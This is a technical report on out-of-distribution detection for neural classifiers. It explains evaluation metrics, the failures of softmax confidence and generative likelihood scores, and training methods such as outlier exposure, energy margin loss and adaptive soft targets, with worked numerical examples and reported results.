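# Outlier exposure and likelihood-ratio methods for out-of-distribution detection

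## The detection task, its error measures and two unreliable scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a model's input comes from a different source than its training data. Most classifiers cannot decline an input, so one that covers ten genera of bacteria will assign one of those ten names to any stretch of DNA, including DNA from a genus still unknown when the developers gathered their data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria still unknown. A detector should flag OOD inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over.

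Two methods for building such a detector are outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), and the likelihood-ratio method of Ren and colleagues. Each corrects a simpler existing score.

### The task

A detector takes a trained model and one input $x$ of unknown origin. It computes a single number, the score $s(x)$, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold $\delta$. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual input. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Igeood* (2022), the detector flags an input when its score is at or below $\delta$.

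Data from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, and everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). The detector must classify one input at a time, and its designer usually does not know what the OOD inputs will look like. Choi, Jang and Alemi, in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), concede that the problem may seem ill-posed, since it means judging whether two distributions are the same with only a single sample from one of them.

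"A different source" is vague, and in practice researchers narrow it. Ren and colleagues count an input as OOD when its true class is not one of the training classes. Lu, Wang and colleagues use much the same criterion in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). They distinguish the task from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on inputs that belong to a training class.

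A semantic shift is a change in what the input shows. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, a photograph of a mushroom is a semantic shift because it fits none of the classes. A covariate shift changes how the input shows its subject but not its class, as when the colour is removed from a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Whether a detector should flag the grey ship depends on whether the classifier still classifies it correctly, and the literature is inconsistent about this. Ren and colleagues' definition of OOD data excludes the grey ship, yet they tune their image detector using grey-scale CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

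Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data more closely than far-OOD inputs do, but there is no agreed boundary between the two. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has the classes "automobile" and "truck", an image from the CIFAR-100 class "pickup truck" is near OOD. Many people would call a pickup a truck, so the label "truck" would not be clearly wrong. A house number from SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs, is far OOD for the same classifier.

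### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, four of them OOD and six in-distribution:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | OOD | OOD | in | OOD | in | in | in | OOD | in | in |

A threshold of 0.65 catches three of the four OOD inputs and wrongly flags one of the six in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 0.25 catches all four but wrongly flags four. The ROC curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC also equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, so it can be calculated here by counting 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all six in-distribution inputs,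 the one at 0.70 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. From the top of the list down, the precision at each OOD input is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 81%. Random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test set, here 40%, so an AUPR means little unless that share is known. Hendrycks and colleagues test with one OOD input to every five in-distribution inputs, so guessing gives about 17%. Ren and colleagues use equal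 numbers, so guessing gives 50%.

FPR95 measures the false positive rate at a single strict threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, then report the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags. The toy set has only four OOD inputs, so the detector must catch all four to reach 95%. At the required threshold of 0.30, it also flags four of the six in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 67%.

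Many later papers count in-distribution inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the toy set, the detector has to accept all six in-distribution inputs, including the one at 0.80. It then also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, those at 0.70 and 0.30, so its FPR95 is 50%. The same scores give an FPR95 of 67% when OOD inputs are the positives.

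Swapping the positive and negative classes does not change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In the toy set, it raises AUPR from 81% to 86% and the AUPR for guessing from 40% to 60%. Comparing an FPR95 from the outlier exposure paper with one from a later paper requires checking which class each paper calls positive. Ren and colleagues report FPR80, the false positive rate at an 80% catch rate, and the paragraph that introduces their metrics does not name the positive class.

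### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score comes free with any classifier. The last layer of the network outputs one number per class, the logit $l_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline detector that uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability $p_k$ that the classifier assigns to any class $k$. A low MSP suggests an OOD input, so the score is $-\max_k p_k$.

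A classifier can give a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. One reason is that the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, so the network cannot put weight on "none of these". Another is that the exponential in the softmax exaggerates small differences between logits, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class 67%, and raising the first logit to 4 increases that to 94%. The network therefore rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes, whether or not the input is familiar.

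Training is a further cause, because it rewards a classifier only for separating the known classes from each other. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. It will be just as confident on any other kind of image whose first pixels follow the same pattern. Real networks use far more than one pixel, but the same problem arises with any information they discard.

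Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST set). Given random Gaussian noise, the classifier assigned its predicted class an average probability of 91%, which is far too high as a measure of confidence. MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because detection only requires the score to rank inputs correctly, and real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%.

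The ordering gets worse on harder problems. In the 2018 experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, MSP without outlier exposure averaged an AUROC of 89.3% over the OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, 73.1% for CIFAR-100 and 64.9% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet it did worse than guessing against Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 33.7%. In about two pairs out of three, the noise got a higher maximum probability than the photograph. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) attributes part of the problem to classes that resemble each other. The classifier may split its probability for an ordinary photograph between two similar classes, and that alone can make the photograph look unusual. The paper proposes using the largest logit as the score, without the softmax, which beat MSP on two large image sets, ImageNet and Places365.

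How different an input looks to a person also doesn't reliably predict whether MSP will miss it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 87.9% against the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 and 91.8% against images of house numbers, the order one would expect. But against images in which every value was randomly either −1 or 1, which look much less like CIFAR-10 photographs than either of those sets, it fell to 79.9%.

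### Log-likelihood under a generative model

The second score is the probability that a generative model assigns to an input. The model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it needs no class labels. Detectors that fit such a model to the training data and reject inputs with low probability date back at least to the 1990s.

An autoregressive model computes the probability one piece at a time. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu describe the image version in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). The model goes through the image row by row. At each pixel it predicts a distribution over the 256 possible values of red, then of green given red, then of blue given both, always conditional on the pixels before. The probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the values that actually occur:

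$$p(x) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $D$ is 3,072. A product of that many small numbers is too small to work with, so the usual score is its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. The same construction works for text or DNA, with letters in place of colour values.

Image papers mostly report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by $D$. Lower bits mean higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. As *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits that a lossless code built on the model would need to store the data. A model that gave all 256 values an equal chance would need 8 bits per dimension. *PixelCNN++* (2017), an improved version of the pixel-by-pixel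 model, reached 2.92 on CIFAR-10. When all images have the same size, dividing by $D$ doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect detection.

### The reversal of 2018

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 test images, although one would expect the reverse. The model was Glow, a generative model whose invertible transformations allow the likelihood to be computed exactly. It needed 3.464 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for SVHN, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images could not account for the gap. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing thumbnails, likewise gave a higher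 likelihood to grey-scale handwritten digits than to clothes.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, so it is not specific to one architecture. It was present throughout training, so early stopping does not fix it. The effect is asymmetric, as a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

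Choi and colleagues reported the reversal at the same time, and two further groups soon reproduced it with PixelCNN++:

| Work | Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) | Glow | 3.464 | 2.389 | – |
| Choi and colleagues (2018) | Glow | – | – | 7.5% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) | PixelCNN++ | – | – | 15.8% |
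| Ren and colleagues (2019) | PixelCNN++ | 3.20 | 2.15 | 9.5% |

Ren and colleagues' figures of 3.20 and 2.15 bits per dimension mean that an average photograph takes about 9,800 bits to store and an average house number about 6,600. Their AUROC of 0.095 means that, given a random photograph and a random house number, the model assigns the higher likelihood to the house number about nine times in ten.

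This detector is so consistently wrong on house numbers that flipping the sign, to flag inputs with high likelihood, would work there, but it would fail elsewhere. The Glow model in Choi and colleagues detected random noise with an AUROC of 100%, so a flipped score would miss all of it. On near-OOD inputs the sign hardly matters. The PixelCNN++ model in Hendrycks and colleagues scored 52.4% against CIFAR-100, barely better than guessing. The problem is milder with DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a generative model on known bacteria, and its likelihood separated new genera from old ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The causes are still disputed, but the observation has held up across these models and research groups.

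Outlier exposure changes the training by adding auxiliary outliers, which are data from outside the classifier's task. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these inputs. The likelihood-ratio method instead changes the score, dividing the probability that the generative model gives an input by the probability from a background model, a second generative model meant to capture only the general statistics of the data.

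## Training a model with outlier exposure

Outlier exposure keeps a model's ordinary training loss and adds a second loss, computed on auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues state the objective in a general form, because the right second loss depends on the kind of model and on the score the detector will use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big]$$

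Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its usual loss on an in-distribution example $x$ with label $y$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ is the added loss on an auxiliary outlier $x'$, which needs no label. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this added loss contributes to the total.

### The loss for a classifier

A detector that uses MSP needs the classifier to give outliers a low maximum probability. With $K$ classes the lowest possible maximum is $1/K$, which the classifier reaches only by giving every class the same probability. The added loss therefore pulls the output towards the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$:

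$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}[-\log f_y(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))],\qquad H(\mathcal{U};p)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled data. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output.

This loss comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They write the second term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals $H(\mathcal{U};p)-\ln K$, where the constant $\ln K$ doesn't affect training. Their main method applied the loss to images that a generative network produced near the edge of the training data, and they tuned the term's weight on 1,000 images from each outlier set. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss, replaced the generated images with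 large collections of real data, and fixed $\lambda$ without looking at any test outliers.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an auxiliary outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The loss on this outlier is

$$H(\mathcal{U};p)=-\frac{\ln 0.91+9\ln 0.01}{10}=4.15$$

The minimum loss is $\ln 10=2.30$. Nearly all of the loss of 4.15 comes from the nine classes with probability 0.01, since $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.61 and $-\ln 0.91$ is only 0.09.

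Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k-1/K$, which is +0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the top logit and raises the other nine. A step of size 1 directly on the logits would narrow the gap between the top logit and the rest from 4.51 to 3.61. The top probability would drop from 0.91 to 0.80 and the loss from 4.15 to 3.47. Real training changes the network's weights instead of its logits, so the actual change in the logits depends on the network and the learning rate.

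If a labelled training image has the same output and its top class is correct, the gradient on its top logit is 0.91 − 1 = −0.09. With $\lambda=0.5$ the outlier's gradient is +0.405, so training pushes a confidently classified outlier's top logit down about four and a half times as hard as it pushes the training image's top logit up. Lee and colleagues found that training with outliers did not harm the classifier, although they had worried that it might. With real images from another dataset as outliers, accuracy went from 93.82% to 94.23% on house numbers and from 80.14% to 80.56% on CIFAR-10.

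If some classes are much more common than others, the class frequencies could replace the uniform target. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned this option but found that the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

### The recipe

The standard procedure starts with a classifier that has finished its ordinary training, and fine-tunes a copy of it. For CIFAR-10, each step runs as follows:

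1. Draw 128 labelled training images and 256 auxiliary outliers.
2. Run both groups through the classifier. Compute the cross-entropy against the labels for the training images and the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution for the outliers.
3. Average each loss over its group, multiply the outlier loss by $\lambda=0.5$, add the two and update all the weights.

The batch sizes are those given in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which reuses the outlier exposure settings. The learning rate starts at 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate in ordinary training, and decays along a cosine curve. An epoch is one pass through the in-distribution data, however large the outlier collection is. Ten epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore use about a million outliers, a little over 1% of the 80 million images in the collection.

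The settings in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments were:

| In-distribution data | Classifier | Auxiliary outliers | Fine-tuning epochs | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | 10 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | ImageNet-22K | 10 | 0.5 |
| Places365 | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-22K | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups, TREC, SST | Two-layer recurrent network | WikiText-2 sentences | 2 | 1.0 |

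The three text tasks are classifying newsgroup posts by topic, questions by type, and film reviews as positive or negative. A separate section covers the choice of outliers, which matters a good deal.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ early on, using validation outliers they made themselves. Some were pure noise. Others were corrupted training images, such as an image with its 16 patches shuffled, or the average of two images. They picked values of $\lambda$ that left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

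Training from scratch, with outliers present from the first epoch, worked better than fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Training | FPR95 | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.94% | 5.16% |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuning with outliers | 9.50% | 5.27% |
| From scratch with outliers | 6.15% | 4.26% |

They still used fine-tuning in most experiments because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more GPU memory. The drop in classification error may not occur in other set-ups. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a different outlier collection, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.63%, compared with 95.06% without outliers.

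### Scoring the exposed classifier

After fine-tuning, the detector can keep using MSP without other changes, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that $-H(\mathcal{U};f(x))$ works better as a score. An output close to uniform has a low cross-entropy, so its score is high, which marks the input as unusual.

This score uses every probability, not only the largest. Suppose two outputs over ten classes both have a maximum of 0.5. In the first, the other nine classes share the remaining half equally. In the second, one other class has 0.42 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each. MSP scores the two outputs equally. The cross-entropy is 2.67 for the first and 3.84 for the second, so the new score ranks the first as more unusual. This order is sensible because, given a photograph of a pickup-like car, a model may well divide most of the probability between "automobile" and "truck" and assign almost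 none to the animals.

The gain is small with ten classes and larger with more:

| In-distribution data | Classes | FPR95 with MSP | FPR95 with cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.50% | 9.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.50% | 33.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 13.99% | 7.45% |
| Places365 | 365 | 28.21% | 19.58% |

Both columns come from the same fine-tuned networks, so the improvement from changing the score requires no further training. Before exposure, MSP did worse than guessing for the Tiny ImageNet classifier against Gaussian noise. Exposure raised the AUROC to 76.5%, and changing the score raised it to 97.1%.

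### Average results for classifiers

The main results in "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" (2018) compare the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector before and after fine-tuning. They are averaged over ten runs and over eight to ten test sets for each task. OOD inputs are treated as positives, so FPR90 is the fraction of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs.

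| In-distribution data | Measure | FPR before | FPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | FPR95 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FPR95 | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | FPR95 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | FPR90 | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
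| TREC | FPR90 | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | FPR90 | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

With outlier exposure, a CIFAR-10 detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs wrongly flags an average of about 950 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, down from about 3,490. For CIFAR-100, it still flags 3,850. These averages combine results on noise, textures and photographs, and results on the hardest sets are much worse.

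The SST row comes from the summary table in the body of the paper. The appendix table that lists each test set gives different averages after exposure, an FPR90 of 25.3% and an AUROC of 90.1%. The paper reports the same AUROC for an SST run that used Project Gutenberg books as outliers, so the appendix table may describe that run.

Outlier exposure also lowered FPR95 with a plain convolutional network, though by less than with the Wide ResNet. The rate fell from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100.

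Exposure also improves calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated classifier is correct on 70% of the inputs to which it assigns 70% confidence. Researchers normally measure calibration on in-distribution data alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues used test sets in which half the inputs were OOD and counted every prediction on an OOD input as wrong. They sorted predictions by confidence into groups of about 100, compared average confidence with accuracy in each group, and took the root mean square of the differences. They first applied temperature tuning, a standard correction that divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, to the classifiers trained with and without exposure. Exposure reduced the error from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

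Part of the remaining error comes from the softmax, because a ten-class classifier's maximum probability $p$ cannot fall below 10%, even on pure noise. Rescaling $p$ to $(p-1/K)/(1-1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, maps this minimum to zero. On CIFAR-10, the rescaling lowered the error after exposure from 9.3% to 6.7%. With 100 classes, the minimum is only 1%, and the rescaling made almost no difference.

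### Density models and language models

A generative model of images has no classes over which to spread its probability. The natural aim is to lower the likelihood it gives to outliers, but a loss that only did this would have no minimum, since a log-likelihood can fall without limit. For PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues used a margin loss on pairs, each made of one in-distribution image and one auxiliary outlier:

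$$\max\{0,\;N+\text{nll}(x_{\text{in}})-\text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood and $N$ is the number of pixels, 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image. After dividing by $N$, the loss is zero when the outlier's nll is at least one bit per pixel higher than the in-distribution image's. If the in-distribution image has an nll of 9.6 bits per pixel and the outlier 9.0, the loss is 1.6 per pixel, and training raises the outlier's nll relative to the in-distribution image's.

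This loss converged within two epochs of fine-tuning. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, so the model now usually rates house numbers as more anomalous than photographs. The detector still performs poorly when it must catch 95% of the house numbers, wrongly flagging 86.9% of the photographs, down from 98.8% before fine-tuning.

Outlier exposure raised PixelCNN++'s average AUROC over the eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%. The CIFAR-10 classifier's MSP did better on the same sets even without exposure, averaging 89.3%. In these experiments, the classifier was therefore the better detector, though training one requires class labels.

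A language model can use the classifier loss because, at each position, it predicts a probability for every possible next token, as a classifier does for its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues added the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution over tokens to the training loss, computing it on sequences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A model that learns to reduce this term becomes uncertain at every position of an unfamiliar text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction gives 13.3 bits per word whatever the next word is, so such text gets a high score.

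They trained the models on Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling corpus, and fine-tuned them for five epochs. The test outliers were web answers, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and weblogs. Each input was a separate stretch of 70 words or 150 characters, and the model carried no memory between stretches because doing so would have made detection much easier. For the word-level model, FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 0.98% and AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%. The character-level model improved far less. Its AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, but its FPR90 fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, so the detector was still close to useless at that threshold.

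### A separate output for outliers

A designer can add a class $K+1$, called the reject class or background class, and label every auxiliary outlier with it instead of training the classifier to spread probability evenly over the known classes. The loss on an outlier approaches zero as the reject class's probability approaches one, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the known classes. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a network provides two different scores. One is the probability of the reject class. The other uses the largest probability among the known classes, which also falls when the classifier splits probability between two of them.

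In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than the uniform target, even with outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained several such methods in the same way and found that they performed similarly. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, a later method with a reject class performed worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. These later results give no general reason to prefer either approach.

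A detector may also have a confidence branch, an extra output $b(x)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much to trust the classifier on $x$. Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to such a branch by adding $0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\log b(x')]$ to its loss, which pushes the output towards zero on outliers $x'$. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the branch's FPR95 from 38.7% to 20.8%. They also took a classifier that scores each CIFAR-10 class independently, so that its outputs need not sum to one, and trained all its outputs to be low on outliers. This raised the average AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below the result with an ordinary softmax.

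### The energy margin loss

The softmax discards information that may help a detector. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, although the second set is much larger overall. Liu and colleagues keep this information by using the energy of an input as the score:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{l_k}$$

The energy is −2.41 for the first set of logits and −12.41 for the second. Ordinary training tends to give in-distribution inputs large logits and therefore low energy, so a high energy suggests an OOD input. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the house number.

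The score works on any trained classifier. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the network to widen the gap between the two groups, with the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\max(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The first part penalises training images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. Liu and colleagues tried $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$, among other values. With these margins, the CIFAR-10 image at −11.19 has a penalty of 11.81² = 139, and an outlier at −7.11 has a penalty of 2.11² = 4.5. Training pushes the first energy down and the second up until each passes its margin.

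$m_{\text{in}}$ must be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$ to create a gap between the energies of in-distribution images and outliers. The paper lists candidate values the other way round, with −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. This looks like a mistake, because with those values an in-distribution image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest searching near the average energies that the trained classifier already gives to in-distribution data and outliers. They also tried a loss with a single margin between the two energies, similar to the PixelCNN++ loss. With that loss, the difference between the energies could settle, but the energies themselves did not, and training was more stable with two margins.

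They compared this procedure with outlier exposure, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. Averaged over six test sets, FPR95 fell from 8.53% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.10% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. These figures count in-distribution inputs as the positives, so they are not directly comparable with the FPR95 values from 2018. Classification error stayed within half a percentage point of the error under outlier exposure.

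The comparison changes both the training loss and the score, since the classifier trained with outlier exposure was still scored with softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10, before any fine-tuning, switching the score from MSP to energy lowered FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. Wan and colleagues later made the same switch on a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure, and FPR95 on far-OOD inputs fell from 54.82% to 50.59%. Some of the advantage of energy fine-tuning can therefore be gained by changing only the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues also include energy fine-tuning among the methods that perform similarly under identical training, so the ten-point gap on CIFAR-100 seems specific to one set-up.

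### Adaptive soft targets

Wan and colleagues propose Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), which replaces the uniform target with one that varies by outlier. They object to uniform targets because an outlier is often more closely related to some known classes than to others. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, yet a uniform target trains the classifier to give both classes the same probability. Each gradient step toward the uniform target shrinks the difference between any two logits in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, and Wan and colleagues call the result over-softening.

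AOE trains the classifier on each outlier with a flattened version of its own output as the target, computed by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the softmax. In the earlier example, with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on the other nine, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 0.51 for the top class and 0.054 for each other class. The gradient on the top logit is then 0.91 − 0.51 = +0.40, about half of the +0.81 under a uniform target. As $T$ grows, the target approaches uniform and the method approaches ordinary outlier exposure.

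$T$ is also learned during training, between limits of 1 and 10, using an added loss that pulls the flattened distribution towards uniform. One version of AOE updates $T$ and the network together, and the other alternates between them. From every starting value Wan and colleagues tried, $T$ moved to between 1.5 and 2 and then declined slowly, although the starting value affected the final detector. The finished detector does not use $T$, so it needs no extra computation to run.

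The case for AOE rests on its measurements, because the theorem that Wan and colleagues offer in support does not establish that uniform targets do worse. The theorem gives an upper bound on the difference between the average MSP of in-distribution inputs and that of outliers. They take it to mean that training should not shrink the outliers' logit gaps too far. Yet with ten classes and a fixed variance, both quantities that the bound subtracts get smaller as the average gap between an outlier's top two logits shrinks to zero, so the bound improves. Their further result, that a finite temperature shrinks the gap less at each step, is correct, but it does not show whether less shrinking is better.

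Those measurements follow OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark that separates near from far OOD. The values are FPR95 with in-distribution inputs as the positives:

| Test | MSP, no exposure | Outlier exposure | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.17% | 19.84% | 17.44% | 18.37% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.72% | 13.13% | 10.62% | 11.88% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.80% | 30.73% | 30.09% | 30.56% |
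| CIFAR-100, far | 58.70% | 54.82% | 46.12% | 45.71% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.82% | 52.55% | 50.83% | 50.53% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.43% | 35.18% | 33.08% | 34.61% |

The near-OOD results for CIFAR overstate the performance of every method that trains on outliers, because one of the two test sets comes from the same collection as the auxiliary outliers. The gains in the paper's abstract use the better version of AOE for each row, and most are around two points. The one large gain is about nine points, on far OOD for CIFAR-100, but random soft labels, which carry no information about related classes, produced about half of it by lowering FPR95 from 54.82% to 50.19%. Results there also vary by two to four points between runs. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a Wide ResNet lowered FPR95 to 36.30% for ordinary outlier exposure and 35.04% for AOE, so the choice of network affected FPR95 far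 more than the choice of target.

AOE looks stronger with other scores. On the same ResNet-18 task with energy as the score, FPR95 was 41.10% for joint AOE and 50.59% for ordinary outlier exposure. Wan and colleagues note that if the auxiliary outliers have little in common with any known class, the flattened targets are nearly uniform and AOE's advantage over ordinary outlier exposure shrinks.

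## Choosing the auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure assumes that the cues separating the task data from the auxiliary outliers will also separate the task data from outliers absent from training. The loss cannot enforce this because it rewards uncertainty only on the auxiliary outliers, and training settles on whichever cue achieves that most easily. If every auxiliary outlier were a photograph of a plant, the classifier might learn to rely on greenness, and it would then stay confident about a photograph of a bicycle.

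The auxiliary outliers do not have to resemble the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary photographs as auxiliary outliers for a house-number classifier, then tested it on icons and emojis. FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. This is an easy case because house numbers look very unlike most other images. On harder tasks, the choice of auxiliary outliers made a large difference.

### Size, diversity and realism

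In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes:

| Auxiliary outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Adding classes beyond the fiftieth barely helped. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes also added images, and this test alone cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of dataset size.

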